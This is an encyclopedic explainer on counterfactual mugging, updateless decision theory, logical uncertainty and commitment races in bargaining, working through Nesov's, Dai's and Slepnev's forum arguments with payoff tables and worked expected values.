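# Logical counterfactual muggings and commitment races in bargaining

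## Counterfactual mugging, updateless choice and the game of Chicken

A counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory in which a predictor asks an agent for money after a chance event. Had the event gone the other way, the predictor would have rewarded the agent if it predicted that the agent would pay when asked. A logical counterfactual mugging replaces the chance event with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. Bargaining can have the same form when neither side knows what the other's reasoning will lead to. An agent's best move, judged by its initial probabilities, may then be to commit itself before it has learned or thought much about the other side. When several agents have reason to do this, they are in a commitment race, which can end in a conflict that none of them wanted. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum that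 began in February 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $5 if the coin is fair. Every dollar here counts as one unit of value, however much money the agent already has.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it learns or works out a given piece of information. The agent updates when it revises those probabilities in response to the information. The standard rule for updating is conditionalisation, which says roughly that when an agent becomes certain of something, its new degrees of belief should equal its old ones conditional on that thing (Steele and Stefánsson, *Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, someone who assigned heads and tails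 a probability of 1/2 each, and then sees tails, now assigns probability 1 to tails and 0 to heads.

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. For example, "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it if the sky is blue" is a single policy that covers two situations. A commitment is a binding restriction on an agent's own later choices, such as a contract with a penalty clause.

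### Nesov's problem

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a being called Omega that predicts people's choices and that the agent knows is honest. Omega has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Nesov also specifies that the agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build, and that the coin is deterministic, so the agent can't appeal to a parallel branch of the universe in which it came up heads.

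With the coin on the table, paying looks absurd, since the $100 goes and nothing comes back. Before the toss it looks excellent. A policy of paying loses $100 half the time and brings in $10,000 half the time:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing earns nothing whichever way the coin lands. A policy of paying can be better even if the coin is biased. If tails has probability *p*, the paying policy has an expected value of 10,000(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 100/101, or about 99%. At exactly 99%, it still earns a dollar on average.

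An updateful agent revises its probabilities on what it learns, then picks the best act by the revised ones. When Omega asks for the $100, this agent refuses. It has seen tails, so its *p* is now 1, which is above the threshold however the coin was weighted, and it compares losing $100 with losing nothing. If the same agent were told of the game before the toss, it would want to commit itself to paying. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. On tails the agent then chooses between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it pays, and Omega can predict that it will. Any penalty above $100 would work. An agent that foresees its own refusal should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on such a contract.

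Nesov then rules out the contract by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. If the agent pays, it must do so because of how it makes decisions.

### Choosing without updating

A few months later, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a way of deciding that does this. It describes an agent as a program that receives an input (everything it remembers and perceives) and returns an output (its choice). The agent cares about how certain other programs run, including the physical world, and it picks the output with the best expected consequences across all of them. It still counts runs that its input seems to rule out, because something in those runs may contain a prediction of its choice, and so the choice may affect them.

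Dai works through the mugging as a short program, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the agent is told "heads" and loses the $100 if it outputs "give $100". If the coin lands tails, it gains $10,000 if Omega predicts that it would have output "give $100" when told "heads". Assuming Omega predicts correctly, an agent that gives ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that keeps its money ends with $100 either way. Giving is better by $4,950 on average, as in Nesov's version, so the agent gives even though it has heard "heads" and nobody has bound it to pay.

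Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability *q*, for payers and refusers alike. Payers then average 5,000*q* − 50 dollars and refusers 5,000(1 − *q*). Because the reward is so large, paying is better once *q* passes 50.5%, which is barely better than chance.

This style of choice later got the name updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a revised version that selects a whole policy at once. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

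EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where *E* ranges over the possible histories of the world, U(*E*) is the value of a history, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent gives to that history if it implements *f*. The calculation uses no input at all. The agent finds the mapping with the highest total, and when an input arrives it looks up what that mapping prescribes. An updateless agent in this sense still perceives the coin, and it may do one thing on heads and another on tails. What it does not do is let the sight of tails change which policy counts as best.

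The case for paying relies on the average gain over both outcomes, which is $4,950. A defender of refusal will answer that this average includes a world the agent knows it is not in, and that whether such a world should count is the point in dispute. That answer has force against the average alone, but it is weaker against a symmetrical deal, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then hands over $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides ends up with $9,900 for certain. An updateful agent sees the coin, notices that paying now cannot affect what it would have done on the other side, refuses, and gets nothing, also for certain. The payer therefore does better in the actual world, however the coin lands. In Nesov's original, the payer who sees tails is $100 poorer, so the symmetrical case supports being the kind of agent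 that pays without quite proving that one should pay on tails.

Another objection, from the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, concerns the prior. Suppose a second being, "No-mega", gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. An updateful agent that has met Omega can ignore No-mega. An updateless agent cannot, because it must choose the policy that is best by the prior it held before it knew which being it would meet. If No-mega appears with probability *r* and Omega otherwise, the expected value of paying is $4,950(1 − *r*) and that of refusing is $10,000*r*. Paying is therefore better only when *r* is below about 33%, which means No-mega must be less than roughly half as likely as Omega. Nothing in Nesov's story suggests that No-mega is more likely than that, and a third being that rewards payers is as easy to invent. Still, the updateless choice is only as good as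 the prior behind it, and priors in bargaining are seldom as uncontroversial as the odds of a fair coin.

### Consistency over time

Writers on the forum often call the updateful agent inconsistent. The two most common decision theories are causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they are evidence for. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both "dynamically inconsistent" about the mugging, because agents that follow them refuse when asked but would have seen the value of agreeing if they had considered it beforehand. Academic work on choice over time uses the phrase more narrowly, for an agent that makes a plan and then departs from it, and not every agent that refuses does this.

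The standard illustration is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to sail past untied and go home, but once he hears their song he will want to stay on their island. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish three ways of handling such a problem. A naive chooser treats every path as open, sets off on the best one, and ends up on the island. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from what it will choose later, rules out the paths it will not follow, and has itself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the start.

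Ulysses' desires change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a similar case, in which a person plans to save for retirement but prefers to spend whenever a chance to save comes close. The mugged agent, by contrast, wants money throughout, and its preference between paying and keeping the $100 reverses only because its information changes.

The table shows the expected value of each way of choosing in the mugging, calculated before the toss. In the first column, the agent learns about the game in advance and can buy Nesov's contract for $50.

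| Chooser | Told in advance, contract on sale for $50 | Told in advance, no contract | Told only after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated | $4,900 | $0 | $0 |
| Resolute | $4,950 | $4,950 | No earlier plan to keep |
| Updateless | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |

The naive chooser skips the contract and intends to pay, but refuses when the coin lands tails. Omega foresees this, so the chooser gets nothing on heads. This is inconsistency in the academic sense, because the chooser does not do what it planned. The sophisticated chooser buys the contract if it can. If it can't, it plans to refuse and does, so its conduct matches its plan even though it doesn't pay. It can instead be criticized for spending $50 on a binding contract that an updateless agent doesn't need, and for getting nothing when no such contract is available.

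Resolute choice comes closest to updateless choice, but Steele and Stefánsson raise a serious objection to it. They doubt that it makes sense to choose against one's preferences to honour a plan, since what an agent prefers, all things considered, is what it chooses. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, they argue, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* partly accommodates this objection by presenting updateless verdicts as a matter of "cooperating with your past self", a consideration outside decision theory. This makes paying easier to accept, though in Nesov's case the past self had never heard of Omega and made no agreement, so the updateless agent has to honour a deal that it *would* have made. Many people do seem able to hold to a plan. In the experiment behind *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*,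 most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. The experiment doesn't show which of them chose well.

### Chicken

In the mugging, one agent faces a predictor whose rules are fixed, while in bargaining two agents with their own aims face each other. Chicken is the simplest game that captures the dangers of bargaining. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can dare (hold course) or swerve. The table lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

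| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

These are the payoffs in Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness*, except that the table has 1/2 where the paper has an unspecified number ε between 0 and 1.

Alice does better to dare if Bob swerves, and far better to swerve if he dares, so neither act is always best. If she has to choose without seeing his move, and thinks he will dare with probability *q*, her expected payoff is −10*q* from daring and −(1 + *q*)/2 from swerving. Because a crash is so much worse than swerving, daring is the better bet only if *q* is below 1/19, a little over 5%.

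Commitment changes the problem. In the standard example, which Macé and colleagues quote from an earlier essay, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the car. Suppose Alice does this and Bob sees it. She can no longer swerve, so he must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and he swerves. Alice gets 0, her best result. She gains by giving up an option, but only because of how Bob responds, so he has to see her do it. The commitment also has to be irrevocable, because if Bob thinks Alice has a spare wheel, he may dare and wait for her to use it. Finally, Bob must still be able to swerve and must prefer swerving to crashing.

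If Bob can predict Alice, she does not need to go first. Macé and colleagues let a perfect predictor move before Alice, who sees its move and then makes her own. She can follow any of four policies, and the predictor picks its best reply to the one she follows.

| Alice's policy | Predictor's best reply | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | Dare | −1 |
| Swerve if it swerves, dare if it dares | Swerve | −1/2 |
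| Dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares | Dare | −1 |
| Always dare | Swerve | 0 |

An updateful Alice follows the third policy, since it is the best response to whatever she sees. She gets −1, because the predictor knows that she will give way and therefore dares. An updateless Alice always dares. She would dare even if she saw the predictor dare, and would then lose 10, but the predictor foresees this and gives way.

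The argument so far assumes that the other driver responds to Alice's policy. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver will dare whatever her policy is. Always daring is then worth −10*p* to Alice and the updateful policy is worth −1, so she should always dare if *p* is below 1/10 and otherwise give way to a driver who dares. An unresponsive driver need not be irrational. Bob may have thrown out his steering wheel before he looked at Alice, for the same reasons she threw out hers, in which case they both get −10.

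## Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact for a coin

If Bob decides whether to dare by running a program, and Alice has a copy of it, she could run the copy to find out what he will do. Until she does, she is unsure only because she hasn't done the computation. Uncertainty that computation alone would settle is called logical uncertainty, and a counterfactual mugging can use a logically uncertain fact as easily as a coin flip.

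*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a computer whose program an observer knows. If the output depends on a coin toss she didn't see, she can't work it out by thinking and has to look at the coin. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, she may still be unsure of the output, but she can remove that uncertainty by thinking alone.

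She can reasonably assign a probability of 1/2 to that digit being even. Five of the ten digits are even, she has no shortcut for predicting distant digits of pi, and without better information it makes sense to go by how often similar claims are true. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) assigns a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of the 10^100th digit, which nobody has the computing power to find. This seems sensible even though the digit isn't random and mathematicians haven't proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi.

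The ordinary laws of probability don't permit an agent to assign probability 1/2 to the digit of pi being even. By those laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is even. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is even, meaning that the first statement can't be true while the second is false. An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is even. By the same reasoning, an agent that obeyed these laws perfectly would already know every digit of pi.

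Logical induction is a way to assign such probabilities and revise them as proofs come in. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements day by day. The agent's prices count as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from them over time while risking only a limited loss.

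Suppose a logical inductor kept pricing "this digit is even" at 40 cents for one distant digit after another. If half the digits are even, a trader who bought a share in each would make an average of 10 cents per digit, without end. A logical inductor rules out such unlimited profit, so its prices for distant digits must approach 50 cents unless some fast method predicts the digits better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses similar reasoning to explain why each price eventually settles. If a price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high without end.

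Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program could produce such prices, but they call their own program impractical. Its guarantees concern the long run and don't fix the price of a given digit on a given day. The program also doesn't make decisions. Once the prover has settled a digit, the price of "this digit is even" moves to $1 or to zero. The theory doesn't cover whether an agent should ever go on acting by the old price of 50 cents, which is the question raised by the mugging with a digit of pi.

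### Nesov's digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which Nesov published later in 2009, Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. An odd digit takes the place of heads and the other terms are the same, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950 to an agent that gave each parity probability 1/2 beforehand. Nesov was challenging the intuition that a mathematical truth, unlike a coin flip, could not have turned out otherwise.

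The change makes Omega's job harder. If the digit is odd, Omega has to find out what the agent would have done had it been even. It can't simply run the agent's program, because the program will calculate the digit and find that it is odd. Nesov works through this with the 10,001st digit, which is 5. The agent's program contains a procedure, Pi(n), that calculates the nth digit, and the agent decides by this line:

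`if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then Give("$100")`

With n = 10,001, the program as written hands over the money. But Omega alters it first. It takes out the whole expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)) and puts in "false", which is the value the expression would have if the digit were even. What remains is:

`if false then Give("$100")`

Omega runs the altered program, which pays nothing, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000. An agent whose program paid the $100 regardless of the parity would still pay after the alteration, and would get the $10,000.

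Nesov calls the alteration "surgery". As a reply under the post explains, Omega replaces the call to the procedure with a value rather than forcing the procedure to return a wrong digit. The result is a different but valid program, with no contradiction in it.

With a coin, Omega knows what to change in the agent's program, because the result enters as a single input. The parity of a digit is calculated, and the code that does this may be hard for anyone to read. Nesov answers that the right change depends on the meaning of the problem, so Omega should replace whatever part of the agent works out whether the digit is odd. It is clear enough which part that is if everything the agent knows about the digit comes from one procedure, but much less clear otherwise.

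### The argument from writing a successor

The main argument for paying appeared in 2012. Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, had posed a related puzzle about two agents with opposed aims who might trade control of the universe. In the comments, a user called cousin_it restated it as a mugging. This was Vladimir Slepnev, as Demski (2016), in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, confirms. His argument has six steps:

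1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor, that is, a program that will act in one's place.
3. Suppose an AI must write a program P that will face the mugging, with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The AI gets whatever P wins or loses. It can't calculate the digit, but P will be able to.
4. The AI has only one thing to decide about P: whether P pays if Omega asks.
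5. Deciding this is the same as taking or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
6. So an AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi should have P pay. By step 1 it should also pay when it faces the mugging itself, even if it already has the means to calculate the digit.

At even odds, the bet in step 5 is clearly favourable. Slepnev concluded that an AI should freeze its initial uncertainty about mathematics into its aims, but allowed that the argument might show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty. A week later, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), he called the frozen uncertainty a "logical prior".

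Steps 2 to 5 are hard to fault, since any agent that takes favourable bets will want its successor to pay. The argument depends mainly on step 1. Someone could agree that the AI should write a program that pays, and still deny that an agent should pay when nobody wrote it to do so. A commenter on Slepnev's post says that a logical prior is very likely right for deciding what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking what decision theory he himself should follow. The argument is therefore close to decisive for a designer, but applying it to an agent that already knows the digit assumes that the agent should obey its less informed earlier self.

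Slepnev himself worried that the conclusion goes too far, and that an agent that knows that 2 + 2 = 4 would have to accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. The successor argument doesn't require this. A writer who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 sees a deal that rewards it only if 2 + 2 = 5 as a sure loss of $100, and will write a program that refuses. Strangely, though, P must pay even if it finds the millionth digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, because its writer didn't find it obvious.

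An agent that pays in the mugging can still have good reason to calculate in other situations. Slepnev (2013), in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, wants an agent that pays in the mugging but works out the digit if someone offers it a straight bet. An even-money bet of $100 on the parity is worth nothing on average to an agent that guesses, while an agent that calculates first wins $100 for certain. To get both behaviours, Slepnev's proposed agent chooses which program to run next, judging the candidates by its logical prior, instead of choosing an answer directly. "Calculate the digit, then bet on the right side" does well whether the digit is odd or even. In the mugging, "pay" does better than "calculate, then refuse if the digit is the one that costs money".

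This leaves open where the logical prior comes from. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016) points out that the prior has to give some probability to inconsistent possibilities. But it can't be arbitrary. Demski notes that giving every statement a probability of 1/2 doesn't work, because the probabilities of a digit's ten possible values would then add up to 5.

### Whether the other branch exists

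In Dai's thread, Nesov first objected to step 4. He argued that P doesn't need a fixed answer because it can calculate the digit and act differently depending on whether it is odd or even. A commenter, Tyrrell, replied that this adds nothing. In Slepnev's version, Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so P learns the parity from the request itself and never uses an instruction for an even digit. Nesov accepted that P had only one decision to make, but he thought it should refuse to pay.

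His reason was that an agent may learn where it is from an observation, but may learn which worlds exist at all from a mathematical fact. Under Slepnev's post he explained this with boxes and calculators. An agent that opens a box and finds it empty learns that it is in one of the worlds where the box is empty, and the worlds where the box is full are still among those it cares about. A working calculator shows the same digit of pi in every world, so an agent that reads it learns that half of the worlds it thought it cared about never existed. The policy of paying was supposed to earn $10,000 in that half, so the agent would be giving up $100 for nothing.

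Slepnev first wrote that this killed his argument, then added that it didn't. Dai pressed Nesov with a variation. In terms of the mugging, Omega explains the game before it reveals the digit, while the agent can't calculate it, and offers to replace the agent with one that will pay. By the agent's probabilities at that point, the replacement is worth $4,950 more. Dai asked what decision theory would turn that down. Nesov replied that he was confused and no longer knew which decision was right. In the later discussion he still leaned towards refusing, but he called it a new problem that breaks the assumptions of updateless decision theory.

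Dai's variation shows that an agent which hasn't yet calculated the digit will want to become a payer. Nesov could accept this and still hold that an agent which *has* calculated it gains nothing by paying. His distinction has another weakness, which is that the coin in his original mugging was deterministic, so the state of the world before the toss already ruled out heads and the $10,000. If only branches that exist count, the argument against paying on the digit seems to apply to the coin too. A defender of the distinction can answer that a slightly different starting state would have given heads, while no starting state gives a different digit of pi. That difference is real, but it doesn't by itself show that an agent should care about worlds that are merely false and not about worlds that are impossible.

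The symmetrical deal, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, also works when the digit replaces the coin. An agent that pays on either parity again does better in the actual world than one that ignores the impossible parity. So an agent may have reason to consider what it would do if the digit were different, even if it cares only about worlds that exist. But the deal makes sense only if there is some fact about what the agent would do in that case.

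### If 1 were even

Dai denied that there is such a fact. In a comment on Nesov's post, he asked what happens if Omega replaces the digit of pi with something simpler, such as the number 0. Omega would then ask for $100 because 0 is even, and say that it would have rewarded an agent that pays if 0 had been odd. If an agent should refuse, Dai asked, what is special about the 10,000th digit of pi? If it should pay, how does anyone compute what it would have done if 0 had been odd, or 1 even?

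Dai concluded that "what you would do if 1 was even" has no objective answer, and neither does the same question about the digit of pi. The answer Omega gets depends on how its program makes the alteration. An agent that knew the program could rewrite itself so that Omega's method gave the answer that brings the reward, but the right rewrite would vary from one Omega to the next. Dai inferred that if such problems count as fair tests, no decision theory can guarantee that an agent using it will never want to replace it.

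Another commenter's example, what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8, shows how the arbitrariness arises. Someone who multiplies digit by digit gets 8 for the units and 3 for the tens, which makes 38. But a computer that multiplies in binary never uses the step 3 × 3, so changing that step has no obvious effect on its answer. Both methods normally give 39. The same can happen in the mugging. An agent might calculate the digit twice, by two different methods, and refuse to pay if the results disagree. Omega will conclude that the agent refuses if it replaces one result, but may conclude that the agent pays if it replaces both.

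Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree. The 10,000th digit of pi has almost no bearing on anything else the agent knows, so one can find where knowledge of it enters the agent's reasoning and see what would change if the digit were different. The parity of 1 bears on nearly everything, so doing the same with it would be hard. Nesov trusted that the idea extends to such cases, but Dai did not. Dai's position is stronger on this point, since Nesov gave no method for the hard cases. But the successor argument doesn't need one, because it concerns only facts the writer was unsure about, and anyone who writes programs knows that 1 is odd.

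The discussion under Slepnev's post produced a rule that might replace surgery. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay". The proposed rule is to believe whichever has the much shorter proof. Suppose the agent's program makes it pay if the digit is even. The proof that it pays in that case takes a line or two. To prove that it doesn't, one has to calculate a million digits, find that the last is odd, and draw the conclusion from the contradiction. Slepnev's workshop notes call conclusions reached by the short proof "natural" and those reached by the long one "spurious", and turn the rule into a way of calculating probabilities.

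One commenter objected that some digit might have a very short proof of its parity, shorter than any proof about what the agent does. Under the rule, the agent would then have no way to earn the reward. The response was that a mathematical fact may serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. This requirement would explain why a distant digit of pi is an acceptable coin and the parity of 1 isn't. It is still somewhat arbitrary, because the length of a proof depends on the formal system used.

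### Two ways to make the question definite

The original exchange contains two readings of the mugging that avoid impossible worlds. In one, Dai suggested that Omega might ask what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even. This question has an objective answer, which Omega can find by running the agent's program on the input "the digit is even" and seeing whether it pays.

How much of the puzzle remains depends on whether the agent can check what it hears. Suppose it can. If the digit is odd, the agent in Omega's test run hears "even", calculates the digit, and discovers that the message is false, so it can tell the test from a real request. The table compares three policies for an agent that hears "even".

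| Policy on hearing "even" | Digit is even, real request | Digit is odd, test run | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check, and pay only if the message is false | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The agent that checks the digit collects the reward without ever paying, so it has no dilemma. If it can't check, it does face the dilemma, but Omega's message then serves as the coin. Because the agent never calculates the digit itself, it never has to decide whether to act against its own calculation.

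Omega could close the loophole by tampering with the calculation too, so that the agent in the test run both hears and calculates "even". If the agent relies on an external calculator, Omega only has to rig the display, and the question still has a definite meaning. If the agent calculates in its head, Omega has to perform Nesov's surgery again, with the difficulties that Dai raised. Either way, the agent can no longer trust its result. Dai noticed this under Nesov's post, where he pointed out that an agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether it is the original program or Omega's altered copy. Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, later gave Demski a similar argument. An agent in the real situation wants to keep its $100, while an agent in the simulation wants to pay so that the real one gets $10,000. Since the agent doesn't know which it is, it should follow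 the policy it would have endorsed beforehand, which is to pay.

This is a good reason to pay, and it doesn't require caring about impossible worlds. The simulated agent pays to benefit a real agent in a world where the digit is odd. But the reason depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega studies the program without running anything that could wonder whether it is in a simulation, the agent can be sure that it is real and that the digit is even. Demski leaves open how much the details of Omega's computation should affect whether one accepts the argument.

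In the other reading, which is Nesov's, Omega draws the digit's position at random, and this draw replaces the coin toss. Omega drew 10,000, where the digit is 8, but it could have drawn 10,001, where the digit is 5. To find out what the agent would have done on an odd digit, Omega changes the position but not the procedure Pi(n), so every statement in the altered case is true. Since about half the positions have an even digit, paying is again worth about $4,950.

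This reading keeps the numbers but removes most of the puzzle. Even an agent that knew every digit of pi would give the even outcome a probability of 1/2, because it wouldn't know which position Omega was about to draw, and that is an ordinary fact about the world. Pi serves only to turn a random number into "pay" or "receive", so the case for paying is just as strong as it was with a coin.

The random draw addresses the suspicion that Omega knows the digits of pi in advance and chose an even one to collect $100. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that Omega's decision to play is independent of how the game will turn out. Without that stipulation, suppose a share *s* of such Omegas choose an even digit on purpose and the rest choose at random. The digit is then even with probability (1 + *s*)/2, and paying is the better policy as long as *s* is below 99/101, or about 98%. An agent can therefore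 be quite suspicious and still do better by paying, though among real strangers making this offer, the share who cheat might well exceed that limit.

### A case with no precedent

So far the agent has arrived at the mugging with its probabilities and its understanding of the rules already in place. Demski argues that we can't assume this under logical uncertainty, because an agent that is unsure about mathematics is still learning how to reason. It has to learn from experience which patterns hold, which methods work, and what tends to follow from its choices. If a case resembles nothing the agent has dealt with, the agent has had no chance to learn anything relevant to it. Demski grants that refusing to pay is reasonable in such a case, but adds that any other behaviour is equally reasonable.

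A logical inductor gives a distant digit about a 50% chance of being even because a trader could profit from any other price over a long run of digits. One mispriced digit costs the inductor at most a dollar, and its guarantee holds despite any finite number of isolated mistakes. Decisions may work in the same way, since a long series of muggings gives an agent a record to learn from and a single mugging doesn't. Over 100 muggings on different digits, an agent that always pays can expect about 50 rewards and 50 payments, for a total of $495,000, while an agent that always refuses gets nothing.

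One reply to Demski is that an agent can learn about a situation without having been in it, for instance by watching others or listening to someone trustworthy. He agrees, and doesn't require the agent to have met Omega before, only to have experience with problems similar enough to generalise from. He does rule out an agent that exists only for a single decision.

In Dai's thread, one participant argued that about half of all mathematical coins fall each way, so agents who pay do better across a reasonable range of Omegas. The reply was that this changes the subject, because the agent would then be cooperating with players of other games, and the thought experiment contains only one game. If Demski is right, the agent can't exclude the other games so easily, because it relied on other digits for its estimate of 1/2 and would have no reason to call the offer a fair bet without them.

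## Two bargaining problems with the form of a counterfactual mugging

Unlike Omega, a bargaining partner has its own aims, which usually conflict with the agent's. But bargaining can put an agent in much the same position as a counterfactual mugging does, where it has to accept a loss now because a policy of accepting it looked best beforehand. This happens in Dai's puzzle about two agents and a universe, and in Chicken when a driver doesn't know what kind of opponent they face.

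### Paperclips and staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* presents the puzzle that Slepnev turned into a mugging. It involves a paperclip maximizer, which cares only about making as many paperclips as possible, and a staples maximizer, which cares only about staples. The paperclip maximizer wakes up in control of a universe, and Omega explains why. Omega calculated the millionth digit of pi and found that it was odd, so it made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples and put the paperclip maximizer in charge. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples and put the staples maximizer in charge. The paperclip maximizer calculates the digit itself and gets the same answer.

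Either way, the agent in charge has a universe that suits the other agent far better. The staples maximizer now asks for control, arguing that before the paperclip maximizer knew the digit, both would have wanted a deal in which whoever ended up in charge handed control to the other.

It is right about that. The table shows how many paperclips the paperclip maximizer can expect with and without the deal.

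| | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10^10 | 0 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Deal | 0 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 |

The deal multiplies the expected number of paperclips and the expected number of staples each by ten billion. If the paperclip maximizer gives probability *p* to the digit being odd, it should want the deal whenever 10^20 × (1 − *p*) is more than 10^10 × *p*, or when *p* is below about 1 − 10^−10. It would still want the deal if it were 99.9999999% sure that the digit was odd. Once it has checked the digit and found it odd, though, *p* is 1, and it would lose 10^10 paperclips and gain none by going through with the deal.

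The deal is attractive only because neither agent minds what the other makes. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagines an agent that wants paperclips and equally dislikes staples, facing another with the opposite preferences. With the deal, the first agent gets −10^20 if the digit is odd and 10^20 if it is even. Without the deal, it gets 10^10 if the digit is odd and −10^10 if it is even. Its average payoff is zero either way, so neither agent gains from the deal.

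### Winner, loser and two impossible agents

Nesov analysed the puzzle in terms of a winner, who ends up in charge, and a loser. Suppose each agent has to decide what it would do as the winner before either knows which it will be. The table gives the expected number of paperclips first and staples second.

| | Staples maximizer would hand over | Staples maximizer would keep control |
|---|---|---|
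| **Paperclip maximizer would hand over** | 5 × 10^19, 5 × 10^19 | 0, 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9 |
| **Paperclip maximizer would keep control** | 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9, 0 | 5 × 10^9, 5 × 10^9 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here, defecting means keeping control, which gains each agent an extra 5 × 10^9. If both keep control, each gets only a ten-billionth of what both could have had.

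The paperclip maximizer therefore has a reason to hand over only if its willingness to do so makes the staples maximizer more likely to do the same. With these payoffs, an increase in probability of a little more than one in ten billion is enough. The threshold is this small because the prize in Dai's story is so large. If the larger number were 10^11 instead of 10^20, the increase would have to be more than 10 percentage points. The condition is easiest to meet when the two agents decide in the same way, so that whatever one would do, the other would do too. The commenters took something like this for granted. One wrote that there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm, and another said that no human could talk him into the deal, because he couldn't know that they made decisions the same way.

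Once both agents know the digit, the winner can have 10^10 of what it wants or nothing. The loser gets nothing unless the winner is generous, and it has nothing to offer in return, because all it could have given up was control of a universe that Omega never made. Nesov found it puzzling that learning the digit seems to leave the agents worse off *whatever the digit turns out to be*, since it removes the incentives that made 10^20 possible.

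Economists know this pattern from insurance and call it the Hirshleifer effect. News that arrives before people have traded can prevent the trade. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with two great powers, one of which will use advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so at even odds each would be as happy with 100 units for certain as with the gamble. A deal that guarantees 100 units to each therefore leaves 9,800 units of gains to share. If one power's chance of winning rises to 90%, the gains fall to 6,016 units, and at 99% they fall to 879. News that moves the odds from 50% to either 90% or 10% thus destroys more than a third of the gains.

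The gains in that example come from dislike of risk, whereas in Dai's puzzle they come from the mismatch between each universe and its owner, so they last until the agents are almost certain of the digit. In both cases, an agent that knows it has won will not agree to insure against losing.

Nesov looked for a way to still obtain the 10^20. He suggested that the problem involves four agents: the real winner and loser, and their counterparts in the impossible case where the digit is even. The counterparts would know that they were impossible, but Nesov thought they could still reason, and he compared them to self-defeating mathematical theories. The four could decide together by ignoring anything they don't all know, including the digit and who won. They would choose the best joint policy, which is to hand over, and then each would apply it to its own situation.

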